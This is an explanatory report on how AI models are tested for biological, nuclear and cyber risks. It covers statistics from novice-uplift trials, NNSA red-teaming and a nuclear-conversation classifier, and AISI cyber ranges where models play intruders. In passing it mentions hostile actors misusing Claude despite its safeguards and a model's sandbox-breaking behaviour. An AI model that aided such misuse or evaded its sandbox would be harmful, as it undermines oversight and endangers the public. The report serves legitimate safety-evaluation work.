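People with models were therefore about a fifth less likely to succeed. But if one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer person without a model had, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.23. The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, four or more of the nine successes would fall in the model group about three-quarters of the time.

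The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. It contains every ratio that the results do not contradict at the 5% level, and a rough calculation shows why it is so wide. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is approximately

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Almost all of this comes from 1/4 and 1/5, the terms for the successes, so the uncertainty depends almost entirely on how many people succeeded rather than how many took part. The natural logarithm of 0.79 is −0.24. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 1.04 and −1.51, which convert back to a range of ratios from 0.22 to 2.83.

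Hong and colleagues used Koopman's score method, which is more accurate for small counts. For each possible ratio of success rates, it finds the pair of rates that best fits the results, then rejects the ratio if the actual counts are too far from the expected ones. For a ratio of 2.62, the best-fitting rates are about 8.4% with a model and 3.2% without, which give expected counts of 6.4 and 2.4 successes. The actual counts of four and five are only just compatible with these, so 2.62 is the upper limit. At the lower limit of 0.24, the expected counts are 1.7 and 7.1. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

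The trial would have been large enough if its planners had been right about how often novices succeed. They assumed that 53% of the internet group would manage cell culture, 58.5% cloning and 42% virus production. Multiplying these rates gives a 13% chance of completing all three. The planners raised this to 18.8% because they expected people who did well at cell culture to do well at virus production too. For the model group, they estimated 40.4%. They needed about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large (90% power). On those assumptions, about 31 people with models and 14 without would have completed the core tasks.

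A separate panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters was also too optimistic, predicting success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The planners' figure for cell culture was nearly right, as 55% of the internet group succeeded, but cloning and virus production were much harder than the planners had expected.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, it would have needed roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that increase.

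*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that, instead of reporting "no significant difference" for results like this, researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be dangerous and then test whether their results rule it out. Its example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement, which the laboratory trial does rule out for novices using the models of mid-2025. The trial does not rule out a doubling, so it leaves the question of danger open if that much uplift would already be dangerous.

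### Cell culture and the pooled estimate

More people succeeded at cell culture than at the other core tasks, so it gives a more precise comparison. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of significance (risk ratio 1.25, p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This comparison is significant but less trustworthy, because people may have dropped out for reasons related to whether they had a model, and leaving them out partly undoes the randomisation. Hong and colleagues also didn't correct for testing four tasks separately, so one result near the threshold could more easily arise by chance.

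More than half of the novices in the internet group managed cell culture using search engines and videos. This surprised researchers, who had thought it would be difficult to learn without a teacher, and it counts against the stronger claims about tacit knowledge as a barrier.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They treated the tasks as related, so that the results of each informed the estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The analysis gives a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

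The upper end happens to match that of the earlier interval, but the 1.4 is for one typical task, while the 0.79 was for finishing all three core tasks. For the three together, the Bayesian analysis gives 1.32, because it also counts what people achieved on individual tasks. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after they knew successes were rare, so it carries less weight than the preregistered comparison. But it still gives the best available estimate from the trial, since the preregistered comparison rests on nine people.

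Counting only successes also misses partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped novices start the tasks more than finish them. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

### Why written tests show more uplift

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect for novices working on a computer. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

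The models are unlikely to explain the difference from the laboratory trial, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the computer study was less tightly controlled. Ten people from outside the sciences answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience typically did one coding task each. A few participants found some of the questions online. On one long virology task, every participant received the scientific paper describing the method, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model.

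The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) also found large uplift in written work. People with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people using only the internet. The increase in the success rate depends on how many people succeed without a model. If 10% succeeded without one, 34% would succeed with one, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% succeeded without one, 82% would succeed with one, or only 1.6 times as many.

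Even allowing for that, written work shows more uplift than laboratory work. A novice can copy a model's answer on a written test and get the model's score, but in the laboratory the novice still has to carry out the procedure. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some novices must have made the answers worse or failed to get good ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone as a third condition in every uplift study, to show what the people contribute. That is easy to do with written questions, but the language models in the laboratory trial could not be tested alone because they could not do the physical work.

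Written tests can also reward people for recording more of what they find. In its trial, OpenAI noticed that answers written with GPT-4 were longer and contained more relevant details. Someone searching the web might find the same details but not write them down.

Novices also find it hard to recognise a model's mistakes. In the cloning task, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that an expert might have noticed. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no better at requesting the right ones. Experts write most of the question sets, in technical language that a novice would not know to use, so a model's high score does not show that a novice could get the same help.

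Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models came to find them less helpful, while those without access grew more convinced that models would have helped.

The participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of a cell culture. Heavier users did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a considerable benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore think question sets may overestimate what models can do for untrained people, and their own trial may underestimate what people with more practice could do.

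Success also becomes less likely as the number of steps grows. Someone with a 40% chance of success at each of three independent tasks has a 6.4% chance of completing all three. Most question sets mark each answer separately, so a mistake on one question does not prevent anyone from answering the next.

### Medical methods and weapons questions

Hong and colleagues documented the standards their trial took from medicine. The trial meets the requirements of CONSORT 2025, guidelines for reporting randomised trials. Its statistical plan follows ICH E9 (R1), international guidance for drug trials that requires researchers to define exactly which difference they are estimating and how they will account for people who drop out. The researchers counted the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as failures in their assigned groups. An ethics board approved the protocol, as it would for a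 medical study.

Medical researchers now make the same comparison. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that compare doctors who use a language model with doctors who don't. It also raises a problem that biology trials share. The outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, depend on many things besides the model, so they are harder to attribute to it than outcomes closer to its own contribution. In the laboratory trial, cell culture was easier to measure than the full set of core tasks, which was the more important outcome.

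Uplift studies drew on other fields besides medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues place them in the tradition of behavioural science and human-computer interaction, whose researchers have for decades run controlled experiments on people using software, almost always for harmless purposes. Unlike in an ordinary drug trial, the treatment in the laboratory trial changed partway through, because companies released new models while it was running and Hong and colleagues gave participants access to them.

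Weapons assessment contributed little to the experimental method. The laboratory trial's references include no history of a weapons programme and no government weapons assessment. Weapons assessment seems to have had more influence on the choice of tasks and advisers. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marking scheme for OpenAI, and the first marker had more than ten years' experience of assessing threats from dual-use science, which is research that can be used for good or harm. The five tasks divided weapon-making into stages, as a weapons analyst would. The laboratory trial's advisory board included specialists in biosecurity and national security, among them Kathleen Vogel, the critic of public debate on biological threats.

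RAND's scoring procedure may come more directly from defence research. The specialists scored in two rounds with a discussion in between, following the Delphi method, which RAND developed during the Cold War to combine expert forecasts. But the method has long since spread to many other fields, and Mouton and colleagues presented their procedure as social science.

In July 2024, Los Alamos began testing how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, as Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues note in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024). Its aims included advancing the biosciences as well as understanding the risks. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, but nothing in their description suggests that it based the test on that work.

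The taxonomy of attackers by Zhang (not the Zhang who studied novices) combines the two traditions more clearly. Its categories come from research on terrorism, biosecurity and computer security. The idea of setting them before a test comes from the analysis plans that researchers in medicine and economics write before a trial.

### From results to a risk level

Developers use evidence of this kind to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety policies. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged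 that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It acknowledged some uncertainty and kept its existing biological safeguards.

The CB-1 judgment can be reconciled with a trial in which novices with models did no better on the main outcome than those without them. The trial tested models more than a year older, and it did not rule out a moderate benefit. CB-1 also concerns what a model could do for someone with basic technical training, and many of the trial's participants were only beginning that training.

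CB-2 is harder to judge because the relevant people are experts, and there are few to recruit. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on this threshold for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on difficult research problems. Of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have completed it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility,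 and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Despite the time saved, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Both measures of time saved depend on people's guesses about how they, or others, would have managed without the model. An uplift trial would have replaced those guesses with results from a second group working without it. The small number of experts is another weakness. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the judgment depended mostly on tests run with people. These tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

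Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wanted to know what score would have led to a different decision. Hong and colleagues had defined success in advance, whereas Anthropic made an overall judgment from its combined results. Mowshowitz also doubted the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The risk level affects what the public can use. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same underlying model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply to use the less restricted Mythos for biology through a life sciences verification programme. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards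 are just as robust.

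## The US nuclear agency's testing of Claude

Anthropic tests its models for biological risks itself but relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to test them for nuclear risks. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from getting such weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has about ten pages of results from the biological tests and one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks.

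### Secret questions and secret answers

The division of labour follows from US law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make nuclear weapons is secret unless the government has declassified it, and only people with a government clearance may see it. An AI company's staff can read published physics, but to write and mark a hard test on nuclear weapons they would need to know which problems hold up real bomb designers and how to solve them.

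Without that knowledge, a company cannot tell a dangerous answer from a confident mistake. Its staff could check Claude's statements against textbooks, but textbooks leave out the statements that matter most. If one of those were right, the transcript might contain secret information. Asking an official would not solve this, because a "yes" would confirm the secret. The committee in the Nth Country Experiment replied to the physicists only on paper for much the same reason.

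Biologists work under fewer restrictions of this kind. Virologists could write the Virology Capabilities Test from their own laboratory experience, and AI companies share it through the Frontier Model Forum. On a version that requires picking every correct statement and no incorrect ones, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, while experts averaged 22.1%. Outsiders can argue about whether the questions were good and the experts well chosen, but Anthropic publishes no score for nuclear weapons.

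### A year of testing behind closed doors

The agency began testing Claude in April 2024, according to Anthropic. The Opus 4.6 system card dates the formal partnership to February 2024, so the two sides may have signed an agreement before the tests started. Axios made the work public in November 2024 in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Agency staff acted as a red team, testing whether someone could misuse the model to develop a weapon. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

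The models ran in a Top Secret environment, a computer system approved to hold information at the highest US classification level. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use, and believed that no frontier model had run in such an environment before. Bringing the model to the experts avoided the legal problem, because the testers could put secrets in their questions and judge the answers without showing either to Anthropic.

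The pilot was about six months old when President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the country needed to test, for national security, whether AI outputs could pose nuclear or radiological risks.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, and it still does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations. The agency gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive information. Anthropic therefore relies partly on a summary it cannot check when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

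The published accounts also omit details that would help outsiders interpret a reassuring result, such as how many people took part, what tasks they set and whether they had a version of Claude without safeguards. For its biological tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the agency tested the ordinary Claude, a reassuring result might mean only that the model refused to answer, as one of the models in RAND's study of biological attacks often did.

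The agency and Anthropic went on to build a safeguard together, which Anthropic presents as a precaution against models becoming more capable. A cautious company might have built it even after a reassuring result, so the safeguard doesn't show that the testers found something alarming.

### From warning signs to a classifier

After the year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. This may have made the list less complete, because such a list also shows its readers what matters in weapons development, which gave the NNSA a reason to leave out the most revealing signs.

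Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign, and they compare it to an email spam filter. The two organisations needed examples to test its accuracy, but neither could share all of its own, because the agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

The test used synthetic prompts, artificial messages that Anthropic generated from examples supplied by the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the labels matched what its experts expected. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. If the final figures came from prompts that had already guided these adjustments, they probably overstate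 the classifier's performance slightly.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, labelled the other 5.2% benign, and did not flag any benign prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, but Axios later corrected this.

These figures are enough to work out roughly what the test set looked like. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if *h* is the harmful share of the prompts,

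0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful. A set of 300 would contain about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier would have missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones. Finding no false alarms among 80 benign prompts doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80.

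Even a low rate of false alarms matters a lot in real use, because most people who mention nuclear weapons mean no harm. Suppose one nuclear conversation in a thousand is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then recognised these conversations as harmless using hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. Anthropic gives no rate for false alarms or missed conversations in real traffic.

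Anthropic describes one unplanned check of the classifier, in which some of its red-teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work. The classifier flagged them. Because the red-teamers did not write these prompts to test the classifier, the result is better evidence than another round of synthetic prompts would be. Still, people working for a foreign weapons programme would probably disguise their questions more carefully.

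All of these figures measure a safeguard. The classifier could score 96% whether Claude knew nothing useful about nuclear weapons or was an excellent bomb designer. The figures don't show what the model could do for someone whose conversation went unnoticed, and the agency's findings on that are secret.

### Would a chatbot help anyone get the bomb?

Some specialists doubt that a lack of knowledge is what holds back would-be nuclear powers. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technological innovation for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* identifies getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium as the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon. The interviewees also emphasised how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons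 enterprise. A chatbot can supply neither the material nor the enterprise, so on this view, testing what Claude knows about weapon design addresses only the easier part of building a weapon.

CSIS reasons that a model might still help a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. Several interviewees were seriously worried that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, would make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. Enriching uranium for a weapon takes far less work than enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor, so a secret plant can be relatively small. Improvements in the technology have already made such plants harder to detect. Shaw and colleagues suggest that AI could make specialists' tacit knowledge more accessible or steer researchers away from dead ends. Saving a few months of research could be valuable to a government trying to finish before anyone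 notices.

There is little public evidence, however, about how much a model would help a state. The interviewees gave opinions about what might happen, and Shaw and colleagues did not test any models. They also set aside the question of whether AI would help less capable groups acquire nuclear weapons.

Some evidence suggests that weapons developers find chatbots worth using. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) covers an Anthropic report on how hostile actors were misusing its models despite its safeguards. But developing a missile is different from developing a nuclear warhead, and their use of Claude does not show how much they gained from it.

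In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 the company judged that its current models had not reached this threshold. The evidence it published for that judgment was about biology, so outsiders cannot check the nuclear part.

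### What changed in 2026

Later that month, Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its list of thresholds. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. The policy includes weapons development among the fields in which AI could speed up research enough to upset the global balance of power, but for now Anthropic's evaluations in that category concentrate on research into AI itself. None of the changes Anthropic describes in its three further updates up to May 2026 restores a nuclear threshold. A worrying result from the NNSA could still lead Anthropic to act, but it would no longer mean that a model had crossed a weapons threshold the company had set in advance.

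Three days after the new policy took effect, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let users deploy Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). The order also covered the nuclear laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was by then available across Lawrence Livermore, the site of the Nth Country Experiment.

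In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The department could have exempted the nuclear tests, since testing a model for danger is different from relying on it for work. It is unclear whether it did, or whether the tests continued.

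The dispute did not end all of Anthropic's work on classified systems. In June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with the company to look for flaws in highly sensitive government computers. NDTV carried the story as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. In that exercise the agencies were using Claude to test the government's own systems, rather than testing Claude.

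Nuclear testing is also missing from the contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published at the end of June, although the card has sections on chemical and biological risks. This is weak evidence that the tests had stopped, since Anthropic left out several of its more expensive tests because Sonnet 5 was not its most capable model.

### People and rules from the weapons world

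The people and rules for the nuclear tests came more directly from weapons work than those for the biological trials. The biological trials used outside specialists as judges or advisers, whereas for the nuclear tests Anthropic took its model to government specialists who were still doing their usual jobs, under an official whose responsibilities included counterproliferation. The secrecy law did not have to be rewritten for AI. It limited what Livermore's staff could tell outsiders in the 1960s, and it also limits what the NNSA can tell Anthropic.

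The instruments have a more mixed origin. Anthropic built the classifier and the synthetic prompts for conversations with a chatbot, and it compares the classifier to spam filters. The origin of the list of indicators is less clear. Anthropic links the list only to the agency's red-teaming of Claude. The indicators also resemble the signatures that sensors were meant to detect in Project Bacchus, a kind of work the agency's staff would know well, but any older source is a guess.

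The agency's question is close to that of a nonproliferation assessment, but in its public accounts Anthropic calls the work red-teaming and does not cite any earlier weapons assessment as a model. Because of secrecy rules, outsiders cannot find out whether the testers worked through the stages of a real weapons programme, as an analyst would, or simply asked Claude difficult questions.

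## Cyber ranges and the penetration tests before them

The public knows far more about how evaluators test AI models for hacking than about how the NNSA tests them for nuclear risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes how many attempts it gives a model, how far the model gets and roughly what an attempt costs. Its hardest tests take place in cyber ranges, where the model plays an intruder in a simulated company network. When these tests began, specialists had been staging break-ins for about fifty years, mostly to test the network's security rather than the intruder's skill.

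### An attack on Multics

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted a single computer at the Pentagon to serve people with different security clearances at the same time. No operating system then could reliably keep them out of one another's files. The armed forces therefore kept separate machines for different levels of secrecy, or went through a slow clearing procedure before changing a machine's level. An expert panel estimated that this might be costing the Air Force $100 million a year. The most promising candidate was Multics, a Honeywell system that many people could use at once. Air Force staff examined it and tried to break in from March 1972 to June 1973.

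According to *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), the testers had to look for vulnerabilities, judge whether Multics could include a small component that checked every request for data, suggest improvements for use among cleared staff, and work out what it would take to certify the system as secure. Because they had less than half of one person's working time, they aimed to find just one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the procedures for running the system.

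The testers guessed where a weakness might be, confirmed it, developed the attack on a machine at an Air Force research centre and then used it on the installation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They tried to take or alter sensitive data without the system's staff noticing, as a spy would. One early attempt crashed the system, but the maintenance staff did not know about the attack and blamed a disk error.

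The testers found weaknesses in all three areas, including three in the software. One hardware fault apparently came from a modification that engineers made at MIT and then copied to every other site. Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was much better designed than other systems of its time but not safe for a mix of cleared and uncleared users. The Air Force could use it if everyone on it had at least a Secret clearance.

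Karger and Schell wrote that a "tiger team", the name at the time for experts who tested a system by attacking it, can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none. If the testers had found nothing, Multics might have been secure, or half a person's time might have been too little to find its flaws. Karger and Schell therefore wanted the component that checked requests to be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

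### A red team with ordinary tools

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) uses newly declassified records to describe the NSA red team's June 1997 exercise of that name. The red team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba, which in the scenario were trying to force the US government to change its policies towards them. A blue team from several agencies had to recommend how to respond.

The red team used off-the-shelf equipment and software that anyone could find on the internet. If it had used the NSA's secret tools, a successful break-in would have shown little about what a weaker enemy could do. Breaking in with ordinary tools was more worrying, though the attackers still had the skills of NSA staff.

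The exercise started with civilian infrastructure, including power grids and emergency telephone lines, and moved on to military communications. It also had a physical side, which the public learned of only when the records came out. Role-players hijacked a real ship, and the scenario included hostages at satellite-tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said the team was winning by the third day and had used only about 30% of what it could have.

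A Marine Corps general reported that it was hard to tell a crime from an enemy attack, and so hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

### Contests and practice networks

AI evaluators took capture-the-flag tasks from competitive hacking, where teams race to solve puzzles that the organisers have designed to be solvable. A scoreboard ranks the players, so these contests were measuring attackers' skill before language models could take part.

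When models entered hacking competitions, they could compete under the same rules as humans. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* covers two contests that the research group Palisade ran in 2025. In the first, four AI entrants solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, competing against roughly 150 human teams. The second had nearly 18,000 human players and harder puzzles, many of which required working with outside machines. The best AI entrant solved 20 of the 62 puzzles and beat about 90% of the teams.

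Cyber ranges come from training exercises in companies and armed forces. Hack The Box, which trains security staff, opened a range in December 2025 where AI agents and people take the same tests, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). In a contest the company had run that April, AI teams matched people on simple puzzles but did much worse on the final, multi-step ones.

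In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between programs with no human players. The programs competed on an isolated network, where they found flaws, repaired their own software and attacked their rivals. Testing machines' hacking ability is therefore about ten years old. But DARPA's entrants had been designed for the contest, so nobody had to find out whether they could hack at all.

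### Measuring the intruder

The Air Force used attackers to find weaknesses in Multics. AI evaluators use a network with known weaknesses to measure how well a model can attack it. They keep the network the same from one test to the next and change the model.

This reversal affects how evaluators build the test. A penetration tester works on the client's existing network, and the client pays to find its flaws. The builders of a range usually plant the flaws themselves, so they know that a route exists and how many steps it has. After a penetration test the client repairs the flaws, but evaluators leave theirs in place for the next model and keep the solution private so that no model can learn it in advance.

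Evaluators also reset the range and repeat the test because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and they want to estimate how often it succeeds. A penetration tester doesn't need to repeat a break-in, since one is enough to show the client that the weakness exists.

When a model fails on a cyber range with a planted route, evaluators know that a successful attack was possible, but the failure is still hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or evaluators may have given it too little time or poor tools.

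Capture-the-flag contests had already made the same reversal for human players. AI evaluators applied it to whole networks and to AI systems whose abilities their developers do not know.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began testing models' hacking abilities in 2023 by asking them questions in a chat. It moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then to two cyber ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". AISI thanks SpecterOps, an American security company, for its expertise in designing and building the ranges on the company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

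The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, reports that the agents have Kali Linux, a collection of tools that human penetration testers use. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

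Penetration testers usually sell their work by the day, while AISI limits each attempt to as many as 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A run this long contains more text than a model can process at once, so the software condenses the earlier parts during the run.

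A model's score depends on its token budget and means little unless the budget is reported with it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was still making progress when it reached its token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The Air Force's testers also had a budget, but nobody would have reported the number of vulnerabilities they found relative to their staffing as a property of Multics.

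AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If AISI counted only complete break-ins, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and the scores would not have shown any improvement among them.

The number of steps completed can still mislead, because a model that gets stuck at one step has no chance to try the next. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Step counts also do not show why a model stops. It may lack a particular hacking skill or be unable to carry out a long plan.

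Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

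### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of completing the range on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 leaves out any *p* so low that three or more successes would have a chance below 2.5%, and any *p* so high that three or fewer would. The two limits solve

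P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.07

P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.65

The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

These intervals overlap too much to conclude from the completions alone that the newer Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which strengthens the case for a real improvement. Neither GPT-5.5's first reported result on The Last Ones, 2 in 10, nor its later 3 in 10 is enough to rank it against the original Mythos Preview.

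Over a long chain of steps, small differences in reliability also become large differences in completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and a model had one try at each, a 96.3% chance of success at each step would give a 30% completion rate, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. A 98.4% chance would give a 60% completion rate. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement in reliability could double the number of break-ins.

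More attempts would reduce the uncertainty. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, AISI would need about 96 attempts. At $85 each, they would cost roughly $8,200, though attempts with newer models may cost more. Repeated attempts on the same network would still reveal little about performance on other networks.

### Tests that models outgrow

AISI's capture-the-flag tasks became too easy before its cyber ranges did. Its 96 narrow tasks vary in difficulty from those a data analyst might manage to those that normally require ten years' experience in security. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

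AISI also uses the narrow tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas in November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

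Evaluators can only find a model's limit if it sometimes fails. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per narrow task, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges, because without that limit they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limited results understate what the models can do. The limit is a sensible compromise for tracking progress, but judging how dangerous a model is requires the result without it.

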